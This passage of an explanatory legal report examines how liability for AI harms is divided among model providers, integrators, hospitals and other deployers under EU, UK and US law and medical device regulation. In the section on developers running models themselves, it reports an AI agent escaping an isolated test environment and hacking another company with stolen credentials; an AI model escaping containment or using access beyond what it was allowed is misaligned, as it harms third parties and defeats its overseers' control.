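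Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows companies to waive recourse. If so, a large model provider with enough bargaining power might be able to demand the same waiver from a much smaller integrator.

### Harms the directive does not cover

Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim under the directive. The loan applicant whose income a model misread could therefore not claim under it, even with clear proof of the mistake. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand can be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money.

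The directive also excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses the data privately. If a defective AI product destroyed a laptop that a freelancer used for both work and leisure, the freelancer could claim for the laptop but not for client files stored on it. A company whose factory burned down because of a defective AI system could not claim under the directive.

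People with these losses must rely on other laws, which often require proof of fault. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove. Discrimination is an exception because liability for it is strict, according to Hacker and Holweg. But the EU's anti-discrimination directives date from the 2000s and do not specify which company in an AI supply chain is liable.

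Defamation also falls outside the directive. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions in its search engine if it did not act after learning of them. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to companies that develop, fine-tune or deploy language models. A person whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal would then have to notify the company first, and might have no claim for harm done before that.

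A hospital that only uses a defective product is generally not liable under the directive. A 2011 case under the earlier 1985 directive concerned a 13-year-old boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery at a hospital in Besançon, France. The Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not govern the hospital's liability, because the hospital had used the mattress to provide a service and had not made it. France could still hold its public hospitals strictly liable under national law. In a country without such a rule, the triage patient would normally have to prove that the hospital was careless, for example because it kept using the chatbot after nurses had reported dangerous advice.

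## How have courts and legislatures divided blame in Britain and North America?

In Britain and North America, a person injured by AI software usually has to prove that a company was careless. British law imposes strict liability for defective products, but mostly for physical ones. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, no US state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Claims therefore often depend on which companies in the supply chain had a duty to take care.

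### Duties of care in English law

English courts have decided very few cases about harm caused by AI. The fullest guide to how they might rule is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, published on 7 July 2026 according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

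The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between the companies in a supply chain. The triage patient probably has no contract with the integrator or the model provider, so would have to sue them for negligence. The patient must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused a foreseeable loss. The table below follows two summaries of the taskforce's position, Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* and A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting.

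| Company | The taskforce's view | Its counterpart in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Careless user of AI | Likely to be liable for foreseeable harm | The hospital, if it ignored warnings about the chatbot |
| Developer of an application with a narrow purpose | Likely to be liable for foreseeable harm | The integrator |
| Foundation model developer | Mostly not liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses | The model provider |

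One of the taskforce's examples is software that helps radiologists read scans. The radiologist owes the patient a duty of care with or without the software. The software's developer may owe one too, if it knew or should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that a radiologist would find hard to spot. The argument that the developer owes a duty is stronger for a triage chatbot, because no professional checks its answer before the patient acts on it.

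Foundation model developers are better placed to avoid liability because people can use their models for almost anything, which makes it hard to show that a developer should have foreseen a particular use. But this protection may not cover every use. People often ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms, and if the integrator told the developer it was building a triage product, the developer did foresee that use. It is also unclear why a lack of testing should protect a developer that could have run the tests itself.

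A&O Shearman calls the integrator's position the "squeezed middle". Customers can hold the integrator responsible for the product, while the model provider may refuse to cover losses that the model causes.

An application developer may also be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it appears to penalise companies for making their products safer. But the firm thinks few companies will stop issuing updates for this reason, because leaving a known fault in place makes an injury more likely and could itself be careless if a court finds that the developer owed a duty anyway.

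The taskforce treats misuse differently from an AI system's own actions. It compares a developer of general-purpose AI with a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit crimes with knives but is not normally liable for the injuries. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison is fair, because misuse of a powerful AI model could cause far more widespread harm. Pinsent Masons reports in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* that, if the AI acts autonomously, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

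The two ideas are hard to apply together to a general-purpose model that works as an agent, because the model's generality makes its developer less likely to be liable while its autonomy makes the developer more likely to be. The taskforce accepts that judges may need to develop the law before they can hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems.

If nobody was careless, the patient would probably receive nothing from the model provider or the integrator. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but the taskforce thinks it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. A patient injured by triage software could therefore have a claim if the software was built into a bedside monitor, but not if it was used on a website. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law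 treats software that isn't part of a physical product. Freshfields described the review as still under way a year later. Patients in EU countries that have implemented the new Product Liability Directive do not face this distinction.

### The component-parts doctrine

US courts have long had to decide when the supplier of a part is responsible for an injury caused by the finished product. Many follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under its component-parts rule, there are two ways for a supplier to be liable:

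- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise, a company that sells a sound component is not responsible for what its customers make with it. For example, patients whose jaw implants had disintegrated sued DuPont in the 1990s because the implants contained its Teflon. The implant manufacturer, Vitek, had gone bankrupt. Courts generally ruled for DuPont because Teflon was safe for many other uses and Vitek had designed the implant. Under this doctrine, DuPont did not have to become an expert in jaw surgery, but many patients were left with no solvent company to sue.

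Like Teflon, a foundation model has many uses, but its supplier often keeps running and updating it after the sale. Botero Arcila's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (*Journal of Tort Law*, 2025) adapts the doctrine to AI. It suggests that courts consider each company's expertise and its part in the harm, the setting in which the deployer used the system, whether a supplier should have foreseen the use and its risks, and the stage at which precautions would have been most efficient.

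In the triage case, the model provider knows the model best, but the integrator knows that the product will advise people with chest pain and can cheaply test conversations with such patients before the sale. The integrator should therefore probably bear most of the blame, unless the provider knew of the weakness and didn't disclose it. The provider's share should be larger if its engineers helped to fine-tune the model and write the chatbot's instructions.

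Under the American doctrine, a model provider that helped build an unsafe product around its model can be liable even if the model itself was sound, whereas the EU directive makes a component manufacturer liable only if its component was defective. The American rule may discourage providers from helping with integration, even though their help could make the product safer.

### Google and Character.AI

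In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the company's Character.AI chatbots. She also sued its two founders and Google, where the founders had developed the language model LaMDA before leaving to start the company. According to her complaint, Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies.

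The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the plaintiff's claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support it.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court agreed that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and had supplied computing services that the app could not have existed without. The court held that this could amount to substantial participation in integrating Google's models into the app, which was allegedly defective because its chatbots imitated real people.

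The ruling does not clearly separate a supplier of models from a supplier of computing power. The court cited an earlier case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and a judge found that this was not substantial participation. Renting out processors seems even further removed from designing a product. Google's alleged technical contribution is a better reason for treating it as a component supplier, but Garcia would have had to prove it at trial. Google denied making the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

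The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She would have had to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. The court thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could show that knowledge. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider whether either company had dealt with those dangers in the meantime.

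Garcia had to show that the app was a product too. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, explains that the court treated flaws in the app's design, such as a missing age check, as possible product defects, but not the ideas expressed in its conversations. This distinction is harder to apply to the triage chatbot, because the harmful advice is the content of a conversation. A patient would probably have to argue that a design fault produced the advice, such as poor training data or a missing rule for chest pain.

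No court tested these arguments at trial. In January 2026, Google, Character Technologies and the founders agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported for CNN. The terms were not available at the time. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The 2025 ruling still shows plaintiffs how to bring a claim against a supplier further up the supply chain, but it does not bind other courts and did not find Google liable.

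### When the deployer answers for a chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal dealt with a much smaller loss. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel. The airline refused to refund the difference.

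Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another. The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

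The English taskforce would probably reach a similar result. In its view, a chatbot's false statement normally counts as a statement by the business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. It thinks the developers of the application and the model probably made no statement to the customer. A clear warning that nobody checks the answers could weaken the claim against the business.

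Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong, which made his claim simple. The sum was too small to justify a technical investigation anyway. The decision does not settle whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier.

### When the vendor answers for a decision

Software companies often argue that only their customers make decisions. American courts have disagreed with each other about this argument in discrimination cases, where the wording of each law determines whom a person can sue.

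Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software. He was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California held in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

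The court was worried that allowing suits only against employers would leave a gap in responsibility. If a vendor secretly built a tool to exclude graduates of historically Black universities, the vendor would escape liability, and its customers might not have intended to discriminate. The court distinguished Workday's software from spreadsheets and email programs, which employers may use in hiring but which do not take over the employer's role.

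In May 2025, the court allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who chose to join. Workday had said in court papers that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the relevant period, according to the website AI Standard of Care. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Black and Hispanic rental applicants who used housing vouchers alleged that SafeRent's tenant-screening scores unfairly disadvantaged them. A federal court in Massachusetts refused in 2023 to dismiss their housing discrimination claims against SafeRent, even though landlords made the final decision. The company settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting liability. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless independent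 experts had validated the scores, a change that no individual landlord could have made.

In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to move into her apartment. The landlord refused after CoreLogic's software flagged a shoplifting charge against him that had not led to a conviction. After a trial, a federal court in Connecticut ruled in 2023 that CoreLogic was not liable for housing discrimination. The landlord had chosen which kinds of criminal record the software would flag and decided what to do about them. The plaintiffs appealed.

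The companies' differing control over the criteria helps to explain the different results. SafeRent had allegedly designed the scoring formula that disadvantaged the applicants, while CoreLogic's software applied categories that the landlord had selected. But the distinction is less convincing when a vendor offers a customer a few settings and hides the details, as CoreLogic's software could hide them from the landlord's staff. The customer then chooses a setting without seeing its effects, and so has authority over the decision but little ability to check it.

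The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling depended on how heavily the lender relied on the score, whereas these American cases also depend on who designed the criteria. A vendor whose customer always follows an automated score could therefore owe an explanation under EU law and still have a defence to a discrimination claim in the United States.

### A driver and a carmaker share the blame

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury in Miami had to divide responsibility between the driver of a partly automated car and its manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

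In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Together, the two compensation awards are Tesla's 33% share of a total loss of about $129 million.

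Florida law generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. If that rule applied to the triage case and a jury found the integrator 33% responsible, the integrator would owe €297,000 of the €900,000. The patient would have to recover the other €603,000 from the hospital or the model provider, and would lose whatever they could not pay. In England, where joint and several liability normally applies to a single injury, the patient could collect the full amount from the integrator if it was liable.

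The percentages are a less useful guide to other AI products. McGee admitted that he had taken his eyes off the road, and the jury had to weigh this against how Tesla designed and marketed Autopilot. A triage patient who follows a chatbot's advice has not done anything comparable. Tesla also built both the car and Autopilot, so the jury did not have to divide blame between a model provider and an integrator.

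The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court. In July, a business coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce asked that court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (US Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

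### When the developer runs the model itself

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco.

The suit alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance (broadly, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights). Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge and that it had since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after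 the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so it could not blame a customer's instructions or integration. It also did not sell the experimental model to anyone, so product liability would fit the case poorly. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those at issue. Those remedies could prevent another incident, but Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

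Governments have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Boone counts suits by at least eight states that allege harm to children or dangerous advice to adults. British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. These claims test what a developer owes to people who were not part of the conversation, which the contract between a model provider and its customer cannot determine.

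### What legislatures have changed

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the triage case, this would apply to the model provider, the integrator and the hospital. Each could still argue that it was careful, that the harm was unforeseeable or that another company was at fault. The law does not settle how the companies should share the loss.

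Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These requirements may help investigators, but they don't compensate anyone.

Colorado divided the duties more explicitly. Its 2024 AI Act would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers would have had to tell deployers about a system's risks, and deployers would have had to assess its effects and tell people why it had contributed to a decision against them. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. The new law still requires developers to supply documentation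 and deployers to inform the people affected. The state's attorney general enforces it, so a rejected applicant can seek damages only under other laws.

### Extending negligence to model providers

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence should be the main basis for holding foundation model developers liable. Negligence already applies to any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury, including some that product liability may miss. A developer could be careless in how it uses a model internally, protects it from theft or releases it for free. Negligence also lets a court consider the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful functions, because they would pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

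Ramakrishnan acknowledges that existing negligence law would leave some victims without a remedy. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A person who committed the fraud would be liable, but an AI agent cannot be sued, and negligence law only rarely requires a company to protect strangers from purely financial loss. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it.

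A victim may also struggle to prove what a developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule for clearly flawed model behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide. A jury could infer from the behaviour alone that the developer had been careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

This proposal would help the triage patient if a court accepted that telling someone with heart attack symptoms to wait was a malfunction. It would help less in deciding which company was responsible for the malfunction. The original model may have been sound, and the dangerous advice may have come from the integrator's fine-tuning or the hospital's instructions. A rule that automatically blamed the model provider would often blame the wrong company.

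The Californian case *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) suggests one solution. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The state's supreme court allowed an inference of negligence against everyone who had been responsible for him, which put pressure on them to explain what had happened. A similar rule for AI could make the companies produce their logs and test results. However, the medical staff had all treated the same unconscious patient, while a model provider may never have heard of a hospital that uses its model.

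A more general objection is that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. If a model provider tests its model on chest pain and finds mistakes, it creates evidence that the harm was foreseeable. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff used Google's own safety research to argue that Google knew of the danger. If Google had never done the research, she would have had less evidence, although a court could still find that Google should have done it. Ramakrishnan accepts that changing the liability rules cannot fully solve this problem, and wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check that developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

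## Why does medical device law make one manufacturer answer for the whole product?

Medical device law already requires one company to look for dangers before anyone is hurt. In the EU and the United States, whoever markets a finished device under its own name must show that the whole device is safe, including parts and software from other companies. If a heart monitor fails because of a bad chip, the regulator goes to the monitor's manufacturer. The manufacturer can complain to the chip maker, but it must still answer to the regulator.

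Medical device law makes one manufacturer answer for the whole product because parts that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination, and the company that assembles the device is best placed to test the combination. The rule also gives regulators, hospitals and patients one company to contact. But it depends on the manufacturer being able to learn enough about the parts to answer for them, and on the parts staying the same after testing. Neither is certain when one of the parts is a foundation model that runs on another company's servers.

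### The manufacturer's duties in the EU

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. The integrator in the triage case sells its chatbot for advising patients on how urgently they need care, so it is almost certainly the manufacturer of a medical device. The integrator's duties under this regulation already apply, but the AI Act's high-risk rules do not.

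Under Article 10, the integrator must manage the chatbot's risks, gather clinical evidence and control its suppliers. It must keep the chatbot's technical documentation for at least ten years after selling the last device. If the chatbot turns out not to comply, the integrator must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it.

The manufacturer must also have enough insurance or other financial cover for its potential liability, in proportion to the device's type and risk and the company's size. A small integrator may therefore need less cover than a large one, even though the patient's €900,000 loss is the same.

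Article 10 also gives injured people an unusual right to help in obtaining the manufacturer's documentation. A national authority must provide this help on request if it has reason to believe that the device caused damage. Trade secrets and data protection can limit the help, and the authority can leave the matter to the courts if they normally handle such disclosure. The AI Act's incident rules give patients no such access. Even under Article 10, patients may not get the model provider's test results, because the manufacturer's file may not include them.

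Articles 87 to 89 set out what happens after an injury. The integrator must report an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health within 10 days of learning of it, even if it is unsure whether the rule applies. It must then investigate and send its findings to the authority, which monitors the investigation and can start an independent one. If the integrator corrects the chatbot for safety reasons, it must send the hospitals that use it a notice explaining the danger "without understating the level of risk". The integrator must also report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could change the balance of risk and benefit, so the authority can learn of a pattern of bad advice before anyone is badly hurt.

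The model provider has none of these duties unless it makes a device itself. National authorities can inspect a manufacturer's suppliers, but a European inspector would have little practical access to a company whose staff and servers are in California.

### Device law alongside the AI Act

From August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk rules will also apply to the chatbot. An AI device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, and Taylor Wessing says this is true of the vast majority of AI devices. During the negotiations over the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament proposed leaving the AI requirements for devices to device law, but the final deal did not include this. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not.

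The difference for manufacturers may be smaller than the complaint suggests. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, points out that the EU would otherwise have moved the same requirements into device law. A single assessment can also cover both sets of rules.

According to Osborne Clarke, a European Commission proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the Act applies only to a limited extent. This could affect the integrator's suppliers more than the integrator. Device law does not require a model provider to help a manufacturer, whereas Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between them on information and technical access. If the proposal passes and device law adds no equivalent, the integrator could lose that agreement and keep only the basic information that every model provider must give companies building on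 its model.

The changes to device law that the Commission had adopted by July 2026 concern other subjects. For example, NSF's *European Commission Expands MDR Exemptions for Well-Established Implantable and Class III Devices* (2026) describes a longer list of implants that may not need a clinical investigation.

### How the United States treats bought-in software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also deals mainly with the maker of the finished device. The legal definition of a device includes components, but the FDA's quality rules exempt companies that make only components. The device maker has to choose and check those suppliers itself.

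FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software, which dates from 1999, applies the same principle to products such as operating systems. A device maker that uses such software gives up control over its development but stays responsible for the device's safety. The FDA expects the device maker to identify the version it uses, assess the known faults and test the software for its purpose. A foundation model fits the guidance's description, but its provider may not publish a list of faults or keep one version available.

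Hospitals have a clearer role in the American reporting system than in the EU regulation:

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's deadline after a serious injury | 10 days if the injury was unexpected, otherwise 15 | Usually 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act urgently to prevent substantial harm |
| Hospital's duty to report | The regulation only tells countries to encourage reports, though national law may require them | Within 10 working days: deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, serious injuries to the manufacturer |
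| Model provider's duty to report | None, unless it makes the device | None, unless it makes the device |

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, keeps the existing division of duties, in which the device maker must evaluate the finished device and cannot rely on an evaluation of the model alone. The paper changes no policy. Formal guidance could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

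The FDA is considering a risk scale that runs from software that provides information to software that acts by itself, and the triage chatbot would sit towards the riskier end. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives directing a patient to seek emergency care as an example of software that directs action. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when an answer is unreliable. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change the assessment.

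The FDA's main idea for involving model providers is a voluntary "master file". A provider would confidentially give the agency information about its model, such as where the training data came from, known failure modes, results on health care tests and commitments about updates. With the provider's permission, the integrator could refer to the file in its application without seeing the file's contents. Having a file would not mean the model was approved for any medical use.

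A master file would help the FDA review the chatbot before it is sold, but it would help less with investigating an injury afterward. The integrator would still have to find out why the chatbot told the patient to wait, perhaps without access to the list of failure modes that the FDA already had.

### Why Congress protected the suppliers of implant materials

Making the manufacturer responsible to the regulator does not stop patients from suing its suppliers. DuPont sold less than $100 worth of Teflon for use in jaw implants, according to *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill that became the Act. Over ten years, DuPont faced 651 lawsuits in 41 states over the implants. It generally won, but spent several million dollars defending itself.

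Other suppliers had similarly little to gain from the medical market. Permanent implants used about 0.002% as much polyester yarn as all other markets combined. The committee reported that many suppliers had stopped selling materials for implants. It listed silicone, surgical stainless steel and polyethylene among the materials that suppliers had withdrawn or threatened to withdraw.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which became law on 13 August 1998. It protects companies that supply materials or components for implants, with an exception for the silicone in breast implants (Walter and Richards, 1999, *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*). In the committee's version, a supplier could be liable only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material failed to meet the contract or agreed specifications and this caused the injury. Other suppliers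 could leave the lawsuit before the patient's lawyers could demand most of their documents.

A negligent supplier could still have to pay, but only after the patient had completed the case against the manufacturer. Within 90 days of the final judgment, a court could bring the supplier back into the case if the trial evidence showed that its negligence had caused the injury and that the patient was unlikely to recover the full amount from the other defendants. Five members of the committee objected that patients might never get the evidence they needed, because the supplier would have left the case before it had to produce any.

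### How good was the evidence for a shortage?

The evidence that suppliers feared lawsuits was fairly strong. All the suppliers in a 1997 study called legal risk a prominent factor in deciding whether to sell to the medical market. Experts at a National Academy of Sciences workshop warned that the industry "may be heading for a crisis", according to Clinica's *Access to device materials must be improved, say firm*. But some of the evidence came from companies that wanted protection from lawsuits. For example, DuPont's lawyer supplied the figures on its Teflon lawsuits.

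The evidence that patients were going without implants was weaker. The five dissenters cited the 1997 register of medical devices, which listed several manufacturers for almost every implant supposedly in short supply. They also found that people rarely sued suppliers, and suggested that manufacturers could promise to cover suppliers' losses or add suppliers to their own insurance policies. The register does not prove that there was no shortage, because manufacturers may have been using up old stocks, and it could not list implants that nobody had developed because the materials were unavailable.

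A year after the law passed, manufacturers had seen only a modest improvement in supplies, according to Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials*. Suppliers may have needed time to trust the law, or lawsuits may have been only part of the reason they left.

The committee had found no final judgment against a supplier. This supports both sides of the debate, because suppliers were paying to defend claims they would almost certainly win, but existing law already protected them from liability.

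### Would the same protection suit model providers?

The 1998 Act covers only implants, so it would not protect the model provider in the triage case, but its reasoning could still apply. If a small integrator pays a few thousand euros a year for access to a model, one €900,000 claim could cost the provider far more than the customer is worth, and the provider might ban medical uses altogether. Hopkins and colleagues note that a handful of well-resourced companies dominate the development of leading models and that moving an application to another model can be costly, so such a ban could do a lot of damage.

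But Congress acted after suppliers had begun to leave the market. The FDA now expects many generative AI devices to rely on other companies' foundation models, which does not suggest that those companies are leaving.

Many model providers are rich, but so was DuPont, so wealth does not clearly distinguish them from implant suppliers. Nor does a company's wealth show that it did anything wrong. A provider's wealth matters more if the integrator goes bankrupt, since the patient may then have nobody else to claim from. The House committee accepted that this could happen to implant patients, on the grounds that a manufacturer's bankruptcy does not give its suppliers a new duty to patients.

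Model providers differ more from DuPont in what they know and control. An implant maker can analyse a sample of Teflon in a laboratory, but an integrator that uses a model through an API can test only the model's answers. Teflon also stays the same after delivery, while the provider of a hosted model can keep changing it and see some of how customers use it. A downloaded model is more like Teflon, because the provider cannot change the integrator's copy.

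This suggests that any protection for model providers should depend on continuing control. The 1998 bill set a useful precedent by making suppliers answerable for meeting the specifications in their FDA master files. A similar law for AI could protect a provider as long as its model matched its file and it kept the file's promises about updates. However, providers would then have a reason to promise as little as possible. The law would also need to require providers dismissed early from a lawsuit to hand over their test results, because without them the patient may be unable to prove even the claim against the integrator.

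### When the model changes without notice

Suppose the integrator tests its chatbot in January, and the model provider replaces the underlying model in March without telling anyone. The integrator is still responsible for the chatbot's safety, but it has not tested the version that patients are now using.

ISO 13485, the quality standard that manufacturers use in Europe and the FDA now incorporates into its rules, partly protects device makers from unexpected changes by suppliers. It calls for written agreements, where applicable, in which suppliers promise to notify the manufacturer before changing a product. A small integrator may lack the bargaining power to get that promise from a large model provider. The integrator can also ask for access to a fixed version of the model, but the provider may eventually withdraw it.

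The integrator can look for changes itself by repeating the same tests regularly. Suppose the chatbot normally gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of simulated heart attack conversations, and the new model raises this to 2%:

| Conversations in each test | Failures that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of detecting the new failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 or more | 2% | 57% |
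| 1,000 | 12 or more | 0.5% | 98% |

The larger test is worthwhile, and a computer can run it overnight. But it detects only the kinds of failure the integrator thought to test for, and patients may already have received bad advice from the new model by the time the test detects a problem.

The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect such changes. One existing tool is a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, so that it does not need new permission for each one. Such a plan is hard to write for changes that another company will design. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers and that the FDA has been reluctant to make this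 trade in practice.

EU law might apply directly to the model provider. Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on a manufacturer's duties. Read literally, this could include a provider that replaces the model inside a working chatbot. The provider would reply that it changed its own service, not the integrator's device, and that the integrator had agreed to updates in the contract. The regulation does not settle this argument because it was written mainly with companies that alter physical products in mind.

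### When the hospital changes the chatbot

Under the same article, a hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties if it supplies the chatbot under its own name, changes its intended purpose or makes a modification that may affect its compliance. Instructing the chatbot to avoid unnecessary emergency referrals could be enough, because it may affect the safety of the advice. This threshold is lower than the AI Act's test for a substantial modification, which also depends on whether the first provider planned for the change.

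Unlike the AI Act, the regulation does not require the original manufacturer to give its documents to the new one. The hospital could therefore become responsible for the safety of the whole chatbot without knowing how the integrator had tested it.

Article 5(5) offers hospitals lighter rules for devices they make and use only within their own institution. The hospital must still meet the relevant safety requirements, review its experience with the device and publish a declaration about it. It must also justify why no equivalent device on the market could meet its patients' needs, which is hard to do if it has only modified a chatbot that is already on the market. The lighter rules may also not cover a chatbot that patients use at home.

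Responsibility is harder to assign when a device is used in a way that wasn't approved. Suppose the integrator designed and tested the chatbot for adults, and a nurse uses it for a child. If the hospital has adopted this as a policy, it has probably changed the intended purpose and become the manufacturer. If one nurse does it once, the integrator may not be responsible, because a device only has to be safe when people use it as intended. The injury may not count as a reportable incident unless the chatbot malfunctioned, its design led to the nurse's mistake, or the instructions were inadequate.

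### When a doctor uses a general chatbot

Suppose a doctor describes a patient's chest pain to a general-purpose chatbot, which wrongly suggests indigestion. The chatbot's maker advertises it for writing, coding and research, and claims no medical purpose.

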